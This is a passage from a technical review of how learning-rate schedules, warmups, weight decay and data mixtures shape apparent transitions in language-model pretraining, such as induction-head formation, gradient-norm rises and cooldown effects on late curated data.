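| 0.008 | 70% of peak | 0.0056 | 26 of 36 |
| 0.004 | 70% | 0.0028 | 7 of 36 |
| 0.002 | 60% | 0.0012 | none |
| 0.002 | 45% | 0.0009 | none |
| 0.002 | 30% | 0.0006 | none |
| 0.0005 | 70% | 0.00035 | none |

The model left the edge and came back only when the new learning rate was still high. After a cut to 70% of the previous rate, it came back in two runs but not in the third, so the proportional size of the cut doesn't by itself determine whether the model comes back.

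If the cut to 60% in the table's third run had left the highest stable learning rate unchanged, $q$ would have risen from about 1 to about 1.67. Its median after the cut was 1.3, so the highest stable rate must have dropped, from roughly 0.002 to 0.0016. This suggests that the loss surface around the model became sharper once the steps were smaller. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also saw curvature rise in their cooldowns, using a different measure and model.

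Cai and colleagues also lowered the rate gradually, over 3,000, 5,000 or 8,000 steps. The time taken to move away from the edge was roughly proportional to the length of the decay. A change whose duration depends on the schedule in this way is not an intrinsic transition.

Negative curvature, where the loss surface bends downwards, behaved differently. The quadratic approximation predicts that the parameters will diverge in these directions at any learning rate, and a lower rate only slows the divergence. Cai and colleagues add a penalty that cancels this effect before they test for the edge. In runs with a linear decay, negative curvature weakened but persisted. Its largest value fell from about 850 during the constant phase to between 56 and 540 once the learning rate was below half its peak, and from about 9% of the largest positive curvature to 3% or less. Tracking only the sign of the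 curvature would thus have missed the boundary that is obvious in these runs when tested for directly.

### Warmup cut to 16 steps

The same limit matters at the start of training, when the learning rate rises. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 93 and 170 million parameters, using a warmup of only 16 steps and then holding the rate constant at a peak between about 0.0005 and 0.008. In every run the loss plateaued around the end of the warmup. Higher peak rates produced higher loss spikes.

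Their explanation starts from how much a single step can be relied on to reduce the loss. If the curvature along the step, adjusted for the optimiser's scaling of each parameter, never exceeds $\Lambda$, the loss falls by at least

$$\eta\left(1-\tfrac12\eta\Lambda\right)G$$

where $G$ is the squared size of the gradient with the same adjustment. The guaranteed decrease shrinks to nothing as $\eta$ approaches $2/\Lambda$, which accounts for a plateau, and beyond that point a spike becomes possible. (Their derivation leaves out the noise from random batches.)

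The loss surface's largest curvature is very low at initialisation, jumps after the first update and then falls steeply over the early part of training. With a 16-step warmup, the learning rate reaches its peak while the surface is still sharp. The same rate is harmless later, when the surface is flatter, which would explain why the trouble is confined to early training. As this account predicts, Zhou and colleagues found that higher peak rates needed proportionally longer warmups to reach the best final loss. This held for peaks between 0.0005 and 0.004 but not at 0.008.

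The plateau and the spikes are effects of the schedule, since they come from raising the rate too fast. The early change from sharp to flat is harder to classify. Zhou and colleagues' main curvature plots follow one run at each of two model sizes, both with a peak rate of about 0.001. Large steps may drive a model out of sharp regions, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found lower curvature in runs with higher peak rates. Showing that the flattening is intrinsic would require measuring it under a range of warmups and peak rates. If a run with a much slower warmup flattened at the same token count, the high rate could not be the cause.

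None of this explains the transitions in Pythia near the end of its 1,430-step warmup. But the end of a warmup can change the loss curve in a way that resembles the boundary between two stages.

The early flattening also seems to contradict the rise in curvature that Cohen and colleagues reported. Part of the difference may come from their use of much smaller networks trained without random batches. Zhou and colleagues found that smaller batches, which add noise, led to wider valleys later in training. Increasing the batch size can therefore sharpen the loss surface while the learning rate stays fixed.

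### The late rise in gradient norm

People who train large models usually monitor the gradient norm, the length of the vector of loss gradients, which often climbs near the end of long runs. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, reports a 120-million-parameter model whose gradient norm more than doubled, and traces the rise to an interaction between the learning rate, weight decay and normalisation. Without that explanation, the rise could look like a late reorganisation of the model.

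A normalisation layer rescales its inputs to a standard size. If it directly follows a layer with weights $x$, making all of $x$ twice as large has no effect on the output. The gradient $g$ therefore has no component along $x$ and is perpendicular to it. With weight decay $\kappa$, one step of SGD changes the weights to $(1-\eta\kappa)x-\eta g$, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared length becomes

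$$(1-\eta\kappa)^2\lVert x\rVert^2+\eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

Weight decay shortens the weights and the gradient step lengthens them. The two effects balance when $2\eta\kappa\lVert x\rVert^2=\eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, leaving out a tiny term in $(\eta\kappa)^2$, so the steady ratio is

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}=\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{\eta}}$$

If the learning rate falls tenfold, this ratio rises by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. In a normalised layer, halving the weights doubles the gradient, so the weight norm would fall by a factor of about 1.8 and the gradient norm would rise by the same factor. This calculation doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

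The actual ratio can't keep following the formula as the learning rate approaches zero, because it adjusts more and more slowly. Weight decay acts over roughly $1/(\eta\kappa)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\kappa$ is the weight decay. With Defazio's weight decay of 0.05, that is 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. At a hundredth of that rate it is 2 million steps, which is longer than his entire run of roughly 780,000. In an image classifier, he found that the measured ratios followed the formula closely for most of training but lagged behind it at the end.

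Defazio tested the explanation by changing the weight decay so that the learning rate would cancel out:

$$\kappa_t=\kappa\,\frac{\eta_t}{\eta_{\max}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}=\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{\eta_{\max}}}$$

With the correction, most of the rise in gradient norm disappeared, even though the cosine schedule was unchanged. The weight norm, which fell rapidly in the uncorrected run, became far more stable. The loss curve also changed shape and reached lower values, so the correction affected the training itself, not only the measured norms.

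The test is convincing but has limitations. Defazio tuned the peak learning rate separately for the two versions. The derivation for AdamW is only approximate. Transformers don't place a normalisation layer directly after every set of weights, but he applied the correction to all linear layers except the output layer. In the image classifier, the sharp rise at the end vanished but a slow upward drift remained, which the theory doesn't explain.

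In a simple numerical simulation in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025), the weight norm stays level at a constant learning rate and falls near the end of a cosine decay. The simulation has no language model, so the fall doesn't require one. In a 1.2-billion-parameter run in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), the norms of the attention weights rose during warmup and fell during the cosine decay, while the corresponding gradient norms increased.

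The shape of the gradient-norm curve also depends on the optimiser. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) tracked gradient norms in a 124-million-parameter model under cosine, linear and WSD schedules. Most optimisers produced similar curves, but two that use only the sign of each update component produced a bump instead. The size of the rise varies too. In *ScheduleFree+* (2026), the gradient norm changed by only 25% after warmup in an AdamW run with linear decay, and hardly at all with Defazio's correction.

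*K2-V2* (2025), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a large run without a late rise in gradient norm. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, and its gradient norm peaked around the middle of training and then declined, even though the learning rate was falling along a cosine. The team calls this non-standard and does not explain it. Defazio's formula covers only the ratio of gradient to weights in normalised layers, and other things can also change a gradient, so the schedule is likely to cause a late rise but may not always do so.

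### A weight norm that stopped changing

The same 70-billion-parameter run includes a comparison of two learning rates, which is rare at this scale, but it covers only the last stretch of training. The K2 Team had planned a cosine decay from a peak of $1.5\times10^{-4}$ to zero. Once the rate fell below 1% of the peak, or $1.5\times10^{-6}$, they saw the training loss and the parameter norm stagnate. They compared the decay to zero with a schedule that held the rate at $1.5\times10^{-6}$ once it reached that value. Between steps 1.23 and 1.25 million, the parameter norm flattened under the decay to zero but kept decreasing when the rate was held constant. They used the constant rate for the rest of pretraining.

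The team hypothesizes that the smallest updates ran into the limits of numerical precision. A computer stores each parameter with a fixed number of digits, and rounding can erase a change that is too small. This is plausible given the magnitudes involved. At a rate of $1.5\times10^{-6}$ and the run's weight decay of 0.05, each step shrinks a weight by $7.5\times10^{-8}$ of its size, while the nearest 32-bit number below 1 is about $6\times10^{-8}$ away. If the training code separately computes the factor that multiplies each weight in 32 bits, that factor rounds to exactly 1 at somewhat lower rates, and weight decay stops. Less of the decay would be lost if the code combines it with the larger gradient update.

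But the norm would also have flattened in exact arithmetic. A cosine decay to zero over 1.25 million steps would have an average learning rate of about $3\times10^{-8}$ over the last 20,000 steps, nearly 50 times lower than in the constant version. With updates that much smaller, the parameters would barely move, and the norm plotted against steps would look level. *K2-V2* therefore shows that the learning rate can halt a visible trend in a very large model, but not that numerical precision was the reason. A first check would be to plot the norm in both versions against cumulative learning rate. If it fell equally fast per unit of learning rate in both, rounding would not be needed to explain the flattening. If it fell more slowly in the decay to zero, repeating those steps in higher precision would show whether rounding was the cause.

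## Experiments that change the suspected cause of a transition

Varying the learning rate can show that the schedule caused a transition. The opposite test keeps the schedule fixed and changes the suspected cause in the model or its data. If the suspicion is correct, the transition should move, weaken or disappear. If the transition stays where it was, either the suspicion is wrong or something else, perhaps the schedule, determines when it happens.

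Removing a component from the finished model and measuring the damage takes less compute. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, this shows only that the model needs the component at that checkpoint, not that the ability arose because the component formed. Removal can also hide a component's importance. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to match images to labels. Removing the strongest attention head in the second layer lowered accuracy by only a point or two, because the other heads duplicated its work. With that head kept and the layer's seven others switched off, the model still reached 98% accuracy.

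### Making induction heads easier to form

In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice, so an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely at the next "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues found that after induction heads formed, a model was better at completing the repeated phrase "The Dursleys" in this passage but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". Copying would cause that mistake, whereas a general fall in noise would not obviously do so.

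The usual measure of an induction head is its prefix-matching score, which uses the repeated random sequences described earlier. For a sequence of $n$ tokens, it is the average attention that the head pays to the token it ought to copy:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a(i,\;i-n+1)$$

Here $a(i,j)$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$.

An attention head chooses where to look by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position. To find the token *after* an earlier "Mrs", it needs keys that contain information about the preceding token. Normally a head in an earlier layer supplies this. Olsson and colleagues made that head unnecessary by mixing each key with the one before it:

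$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $\sigma(\alpha)$, which lies between 0 and 1. With these "smeared keys", one-layer models developed the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

This result adds to Olsson and colleagues' check that no scheduled change coincided with the transition. If the learning rate alone determined when the transition happened, changing the keys should not have moved it. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because smeared keys also give a model other ways to use the previous token. The change made less difference in larger models, and they rate this evidence as weak for those models.

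### Changing the training text

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changed the data instead. They retrained the four smallest Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, using the original settings, data order and random seeds. For each training sample $z$ in the period when induction heads form, they estimated how much giving it extra weight would change a head's score $f$:

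$$-\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla f$$

The gradients and the curvature matrix $H$ cover only that head's parameters. Deleting the most influential samples, up to 10% of the total, delayed or suppressed the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database records and strings of meaningless repeated characters.

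We can't tell from the released Pythia checkpoints whether the timing of induction heads depends on the end of the warmup, because the warmup ends at step 1,430 in every run. These retrained models partly solve that problem. In one experiment, Chen, Luo and Pan treated steps 1,400 to 1,500 as the period when the heads emerge, which includes the end of the warmup. But the heads' scores rose at a different time when only the training text changed, so the end of the warmup can't be the only thing that determines when they rise. It may still limit how early the heads can form.

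The models with deleted and duplicated samples eventually reached similar head scores, as one would expect if the text affected the timing of the transition but not its content. The heads also did not depend on seeing a particular batch at a particular time. Influential samples from earlier or later in training also worked, and the heads still developed when Chen, Luo and Pan ignored a random 95% of the samples in the period of emergence.

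In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) obtained the strongest result of this kind, using a model with 3 million parameters. They measured how the model's components respond to small shifts in the data and used this to choose which tokens to reweight. Giving more weight to tokens associated with induction made the induction circuit form sooner, while giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

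The effect of an intervention also depends on its timing. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), a baseline model formed induction heads at about step 7,000. Giving induction patterns extra weight during a critical window made the heads form sooner, but doing so too early made them form late or fail to become stable. A failed intervention therefore doesn't rule out a suspected cause, because it may have come at the wrong time.

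### Steps, tokens and a date that moves both ways

Operators also control the batch size and the context size (the length of the sequences). In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider varied both in models with 50 to 350 million parameters, each trained on 1 billion tokens. They fitted three straight segments to each curve of prefix-matching scores and took the end of the first, flat segment as the onset. After adding six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, they found that the number of steps $U$ before the onset roughly follows

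$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

for batches of $B$ sequences with $C$ tokens each. Every step processes $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens before the onset is

$$N = UBC = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Increasing the batch size makes the heads form after fewer steps but more tokens, because each step becomes more useful, but not in proportion to the extra text. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by about 23% and raises the number of tokens by about 55%. Doubling the context size cuts steps by about 35% and raises tokens by about 30%.

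The next table gives onsets averaged over three seeds at a context size of 1,024. The warmup lengths, token counts and shares of the run are calculated from the training settings.

| Batch size | Warmup (steps) | Onset (steps) | Onset (million tokens) | Share of run before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 610 | 3,200 | 53 | 5% |
| 128 | 76 | 970 | 127 | 13% |
| 512 | 19 | 810 | 426 | 43% |

Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 reduces the number of steps by only 16%, although the formula predicts 40%. Beyond some size, adding more text to a batch hardly improves the update.

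All these runs had the same peak learning rate, $5\times10^{-4}$, and a cosine schedule with a warmup of 1% of the run. The warmup therefore ended at 10 million tokens in every run, well before the heads formed. The schedules were identical in tokens but not in steps, since the run with batches of 16 took 32 times as many steps as the run with batches of 512. Cumulative learning rate doesn't align the onsets either. Assuming the cosine falls to zero, the onset came after the equivalent of about 2,900 steps at the peak rate for the smallest batch in the table and about 700 for the largest.

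Aoyama and colleagues kept batch and context size fixed and varied the share of sequences that contain a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the heads' scores rise faster after the onset, but it did not clearly move the onset (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12). They tested only a handful of settings, so a real shift is still possible. The heads didn't form at all when only 30% of sequences contained a repeated pair. Some of the apparent acceleration in Chen, Luo and Pan's runs may likewise have been a steeper rise instead of an earlier start.

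Aoyama and colleagues also generated text from the statistics of natural word pairs, controlling how often a token recurs in a sequence (frequency) and how often the same token follows it again (reliability). Across 60 models, lowering either far enough prevented the heads from forming. At 10% reliability they never formed, however often tokens recurred. A learning-rate schedule therefore can't make the heads form when copying doesn't help the model predict the text.

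### Tracing a delay to one component

Singh and colleagues studied what happens during the delay. They gave a model two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of one of the same characters to label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model could solve the task only by finding the matching image and copying its label. The loss plateaued while the model guessed between the two labels, then fell suddenly.

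To find out why, the researchers used clamping, which means fixing some internal computations at their correct values throughout training while the model learns the rest. They found three interacting components. The first passes information about the previous token forward, the second matches the current image to an earlier one, and the third copies the label to the output. When either the matching or the copying component was the only one left to learn, the model learned it smoothly. The sudden drop came from having to learn the components together.

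A reduced version of their toy model shows how this works. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the components, and let the loss be

$$L = \tfrac12(1-abc)^2$$

Under gradient descent with small steps, $a$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc$$

where $t$ is the cumulative learning rate. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, this becomes $1-a$, and $a$ covers 63% of the distance to its final value in one unit of $t$. If all three start at 0.01, each holds back the others. They take about 90 units to reach 0.1, during which the loss falls by only 0.2%. In the next ten units it falls by more than 90%. The learning rate can be constant throughout.

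Clamping also showed why some data changes delayed the transition. Adding more kinds of character slowed learning of the matching component but not the copying component, and adding more labels did the reverse. Both changes delayed the drop in the full model's loss, so the loss curve alone would not have shown which component was responsible. The task is far simpler than language, so the method is more likely to apply to language models than the particular delays are.

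### Suppressing attention to grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied a different transition, in 12-layer BERT models, which are masked language models that learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. During ordinary training, the loss drops steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Early in that drop, some attention heads start linking grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon after, the model improves on BLiMP, a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair.

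They changed the strength of these links by adding a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{masked}} + \lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

The sum covers pairs of grammatically related words, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words in a pair. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses attention between these words, and a negative one encourages it. The next table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks.

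| Attention to grammatical links | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

Permanent suppression removed the clear onset of both the grammatical links and the later improvement in grammar. The model kept some grammatical ability, since it still scored above the 50% on BLiMP that guessing would give. Encouraging the links helped early on but ended with a much higher loss and no gain in grammar, so the links seem important for grammar but not enough to improve it. The added term may also have affected more than grammar, because grammatically related words are often close together and penalising attention between them discourages attention to nearby words in general. Penalising attention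 between unrelated words at the same distances would help separate the two effects.

In the suppressed models, the loss curve bent at about step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training. The learning rate was still rising then, because the warmup lasted 10,000 steps, but the ordinary models had the same warmup and their loss curve did not bend at that point. Without that comparison, an observer might have blamed the warmup. Chen and colleagues attribute the early bend to an alternative strategy that competes with grammatical attention.

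Suppressing the links for 3,000 steps made them form sooner and more strongly once the penalty was removed, although the advantage in loss faded with longer training. Longer suppression weakened the later transition, and long enough suppression prevented it. Models were worst when the penalty ended while the alternative strategy was emerging. A temporary imposed change can therefore determine which transition a model goes through and when.

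### What a movable date shows

The toy model shows how a schedule can change when a transition happens without changing its content. The drop comes after about 100 units of cumulative learning rate, which takes 100,000 steps at a constant rate of 0.001 and 200,000 steps at 0.0005. The same three components cause the drop in both runs, so a difference in timing alone doesn't make the transition an artefact.

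A boundary that followed the learning-rate schedule and didn't respond to changes in its supposed cause would be stronger evidence of an artefact. Induction heads do respond to changes in architecture and training text, and similar heads form at widely different points in training. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether models that form them early develop the same abilities as models that form them late. Similar head scores don't settle this, because they measure only one mechanism.

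Most of these models are small. Aoyama and colleagues trained no model larger than 350 million parameters, and they observed the larger Pythia models at only one combination of batch and context size. Their finding that model size doesn't affect the onset therefore has little support above 350 million parameters. Chen, Luo and Pan also looked for influential text in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but they did not retrain those models to test the text's effect.

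None of these comparisons varied the learning rate together with the suspected cause. Chen, Luo and Pan kept Pythia's schedule, Aoyama and colleagues used one peak rate, and Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used one rate and one warmup. A fuller test would retrain a model with and without the influential text, under both a short and a long warmup. If removing the text delayed the heads under both warmups, the effect of removing it would not depend on the original schedule. A delay under only one warmup would mean that the text's effect depends on the schedule.

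## Experiments that vary the data mixture and the learning rate separately

Operators often switch to better data at the same step where they start lowering the learning rate. To find out what each change does, researchers can branch several runs from one checkpoint, making each change alone in some runs and both together in another. They also need a measure that stays comparable when the data change, which rules out training loss.

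Results in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), a study of more than 250 runs, show how large the error can be. A 630-million-parameter model trained on web text, but not yet on the mathematics data, had a loss of 2.815 nats on held-out web text and 2.147 on held-out mathematics. Switching its batches from web text to mathematics would therefore have lowered the training loss by 0.67 nats before any update to the model. A mixture with one quarter mathematics would have lowered it by 0.17.

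The researchers scored every finished model on the same two held-out sets, one of web text and one of mathematics. A single set would not have been enough because, at a constant learning rate, the runs with lower loss on mathematics usually had higher loss on web text, so which model looked better depended on the set.

### Four runs and an interaction

The smallest design that separates a data change from a cooldown has four runs of equal length from one checkpoint. One run continues unchanged, one changes only the data, one only lowers the learning rate, and one does both. Let $Y_{00}$, $Y_{10}$, $Y_{01}$ and $Y_{11}$ be their scores, with the first subscript for the data and the second for the cooldown. The interaction is the difference that the cooldown makes to the effect of the new data:

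$$I = (Y_{11}-Y_{01}) - (Y_{10}-Y_{00})$$

The total change then has three parts:

$$Y_{11}-Y_{00} = (Y_{10}-Y_{00}) + (Y_{01}-Y_{00}) + I$$

If $I$ is zero, the data and the cooldown each account for a fixed share of the change. If $I$ is large, the data's share has no single value, because the data have a different effect at the old learning rate than during a cooldown.

In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a variant of this design. They trained models with cosine and WSD schedules, each with and without a larger share of curated text over the last 10% of training, which was also the cooldown for WSD. WSD with curated text had the highest average over six benchmarks, at 38.10. WSD scored lower without the curated text, but cosine scored slightly higher without it.

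That ordering alone makes the interaction positive. If the curated text raised the score by $a$ points under WSD and lowered it by $b$ points under cosine, then $I = a + b$. The small loss under cosine could be due to chance, but $I$ stays positive as long as the curated text helped more under WSD than under cosine.

Li and colleagues conjecture that a model needs time to adapt to new text and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this. The schedules they illustrate in a separate comparison, which fall from 0.001 to 0.0001, support the conjecture. Over the last tenth of such a run, the cosine rate averages 11% of its peak, while a WSD rate that falls in a straight line averages 55%. The model would therefore train on the curated text at about five times the learning rate under WSD. In that comparison, which used a 100-million-parameter model and no late change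 of data, the schedules ended with nearly the same validation loss, so the choice of schedule mattered mainly because it set the learning rate for the late data.

Both schedules lower the learning rate, however, so this experiment does not show what the curated text would do at a constant rate.

### Adding one change at a time

A design that takes less compute adds the changes one at a time and keeps each one. *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (Trillion Labs, 2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter Korean-centred model on 1.8 trillion tokens at a high learning rate, then continuing from that point in three separate runs of 20 billion tokens. The first run only lowered the learning rate, the second also filtered the text more strictly, and the third also raised the share of multilingual, mathematical and code text. The next table gives accuracy on translated versions of one multiple-choice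 exam, with the gain in percentage points from each added change.

| Language | High learning rate | Cooldown | Stricter filtering | New composition | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.00% | +3.75 | +4.25 | +2.25 | 63.25% |
| Korean | 44.00% | +0.50 | +1.00 | +3.25 | 48.75% |
| Japanese | 42.25% | +1.25 | +3.25 | +3.25 | 50.00% |
| Chinese | 42.75% | +6.00 | +1.02 | +0.73 | 50.50% |

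Averaged over the languages, the cooldown without any change of data added 2.9 of the 7.6 points, so more than a third of the jump was not due to better text.

The other two columns are harder to interpret because no run trained on the better text at the high learning rate, so $Y_{10}$ is missing. One more branch run would have supplied it. The 4.25 points for filtering in English are $Y_{11}-Y_{01}$, the effect of the better text when the rate was falling. The interaction is 3.25 points if the same text would have added 1 point at the high rate, and zero if it would have added 4.25.

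The differences are also small for a test of this size. Fifteen of the sixteen scores behind the table are multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests 400 questions per language and a sampling error of about 2.5 points for each score. All the models answered the same questions, so the differences are somewhat more reliable than that error implies, but the cooldown's gain in Korean is only two more correct answers.

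When the main run's cooldown began, Trillion Labs also cut the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.033, and that change alone alters the weight norms and the optimiser's averaging timescale.

### One checkpoint, five mixtures

In *KletterMix*, Kraus, Härle and colleagues (2026) kept the learning-rate schedule fixed and varied only the data mixture. They started five runs from the same checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and trained each for about 12 billion tokens with a fresh optimiser and identical settings. German text made up 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the tokens, and the rest was English.

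The German text was machine-translated from the English corpus it partly replaced, so the mixtures differed more in language than in subject matter. However, the team chose the translations that scored highest on an automatic quality measure.

Mean accuracy on four German benchmarks rose with each increase in the share of German text, from 45.4% with none to 47.9, 48.5, 48.9 and 49.9%. More than half of the gain came from the first 5%. On the English versions of the tests, the mean changed only from 66.3 to 66.6%. Each mixture had a single run, but if the mixture made no difference, the chance of the five runs falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

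Kraus and colleagues can isolate the effect of the data mixture because the run with 20% German text and the run with none differ only in their mixture. Comparing the 20% run with the original checkpoint would have combined the effect of the German text with the effects of 12 billion tokens of extra training and a new schedule. However, the experiment measures the effect of the data under only one schedule, and the gain could be larger or smaller under another.

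### Saving the new data for the end

In most of these comparisons, better data also means more of it. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* avoids this by giving every run within a comparison the same total number of tokens and the same number of mathematics tokens. Only the timing of the mathematics and the learning rate vary.

The researchers used the 630-million-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model with 2.99 billion parameters, in which a router sends each token to 8 of 64 small sub-networks in every layer. If mathematics makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of a branch of $T$ steps, and the operators introduce it abruptly at a share $\gamma$ of each batch, it has to start at step

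$$T\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\right)$$

If mathematics makes up 25% of the training data, for example, it can fill a quarter of each batch throughout training, half of each batch from the midpoint on, or every batch in the last quarter.

The next table gives the loss on held-out mathematics, in nats, for four branches of the mixture-of-experts model. Each branch was trained on 4 billion tokens, a quarter of them mathematics. Where the learning rate fell, it fell linearly from its peak to 2% of the peak.

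| Learning rate | Mathematics spread throughout | Mathematics saved for the last quarter | Effect of saving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.637 | 1.618 | −0.019 |
| Falling throughout | 1.635 | 1.734 | +0.099 |

With a constant learning rate, saving the mathematics data for the end of training lowered the loss by 0.019. With a falling learning rate, it raised the loss by 0.099. The interaction between data order and learning-rate schedule is therefore $0.099-(-0.019)=0.118$, which is larger than the effect of data order under either schedule.

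The columns show that lowering the learning rate changed the loss by 0.002 when the mathematics was spread out and by 0.116 when it came last. Someone who tested the cooldown with only one of these data schedules could conclude that it did nothing or that it did serious harm, depending on which one they used.

An interaction of this size is too large to be due to chance. When the researchers repeated one configuration of this model with different training examples, the three losses differed by at most 0.0045. The same four-way comparison gives interactions of 0.131 and 0.119 when it starts from checkpoints at 20 and 30 billion pretraining tokens, instead of 40 billion. All these branches start from one pretraining run, so they don't show how much results would vary between independently pretrained models.

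The ranking also reversed between learning-rate schedules in the smaller model. With a 10% budget and a falling learning rate, saving the mathematics for the end gave a loss of 1.679, and mixing it in at 20% over the second half gave 1.611. At a constant learning rate, saving it for the end was the best tested option at every budget.

### Why the ranking reverses

Part of the explanation is the learning rate when the model trains on the new text. In the table's falling-rate runs, the rate during training on mathematics averaged 51% of its peak when the mathematics was spread throughout the branch, and 14% when it was placed in the last quarter.

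This can't be the whole explanation, since at a constant rate the average is the same for both data schedules and the losses still differ. The researchers account for the rest with a noisy quadratic model much like those in the theory section. Some of its features matter only for the new data. For one such feature with curvature $\lambda$, the expected loss at the end is

$$\tfrac12\lambda\,\theta_0^2\,e^{-2\lambda R(0)} + \tfrac{h}{2}\,\lambda\nu\int_0^T \eta(s)^2\,e^{-2\lambda R(s)}\,ds$$

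$$R(s) = \int_s^T \eta(t)\,\gamma(t)\,dt$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the feature's initial distance from its best value, $\nu$ the variance of the gradient noise, $h$ the time between updates, and $\gamma(t)$ the share of new data at time $t$. $R(s)$ is the cumulative learning rate applied to the new data after time $s$. The first term is what the model has not yet learned, and the second is noise that later batches of new data have not removed.

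At a constant learning rate, $R(0)$ and the first term are the same for every data schedule. Saving the new data for the end keeps $R(s)$ high for as long as possible, which removes the most noise. When the rate falls, saving the new data also shrinks $R(0)$, so the model learns less. The researchers prove that if the rate falls by more than about 37% over the branch, saving all the new data for the end is no longer best, provided the new data are a small enough share of the total. When the rate falls to 2% of its peak, the limit on that share is 62%, well above the budgets they tested.

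Because the features in this model are fixed, the reversal doesn't require new internal structure, and two runs on the same text can end with very different losses even if both went through the same stages.

According to *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, the results agree with two other 2026 papers that might seem to conflict. Kotha and Liang found that mixing old data with the new lowers the final loss on the new data. Luo, Sun and colleagues, in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, found that strong learning-rate decay reduces the benefit of high-quality examples placed late in training. They propose using a milder decay or averaging the parameters of several models, which reduces noise without shrinking the late updates as much.

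A re-evaluation curve could reveal this kind of waste within a single run. It plots the finished model's loss on each training batch against the step at which the model trained on that batch. If all the batches are equally hard, a stretch of high loss indicates text that had little lasting effect on the model's parameters. When the data mixture changes, the batches differ in difficulty, which confounds this curve just as it confounds training loss. The curve then has to be compared with a baseline, such as the loss of a similar model that never trained on those batches.

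### Where to start the cooldown

The researchers also ran 19 sets of runs in which they fixed the data schedule and varied only the start of the learning-rate decay. In all 19, loss on the new data was lowest when the decay began well after the new data had entered. The next table gives one complete set, from the mixture-of-experts model, in which the branch was 10 billion tokens long and the last 48% of those tokens were all mathematics.

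| When the learning rate fell | Loss on held-out mathematics |
|---|---|
| Never | 1.429 |
| Last 5% of the mathematics period | 1.409 |
| Last 10% | 1.405 |
| Last 20% | 1.401 |
| Last 40% | 1.404 |
| Last 80% | 1.425 |
| All of the mathematics period | 1.439 |
| A period 20% longer, starting shortly before the mathematics | 1.453 |
| Whole branch | 1.499 |

The losses for cooldowns over the last 10, 20 and 40% differ by no more than those of repeated runs, so they are too close to rank. It is much clearer that the best cooldowns covered between 10 and 40% of the period with new data, in every set and for both models. The best length stayed the same when the researchers replaced mathematics with Python code.

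Starting the cooldown and the new data at the same step is common practice, but it had mixed results here. When the mathematics came last, this schedule beat a constant rate at all three budgets in the smaller model but did worse in all three main settings of the mixture-of-experts model. A cooldown that starts at the switch can therefore reduce how much a model learns from the new text, so a small change in benchmark scores there is weak evidence that the new data was of little use.

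Delaying the cooldown also helps researchers who study checkpoints. In the smaller model with a 25% budget, the best tested schedule introduced mathematics at step 7,500 of the branch and began the cooldown at step 9,000. Researchers could use checkpoints from the 1,500 steps in between to measure the effect of the new data before the learning rate fell, without an extra run.

### A spike in the router

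Mixture-of-experts models usually train with an extra loss that discourages the router from overusing a few sub-networks. For one layer with 64 of them it is

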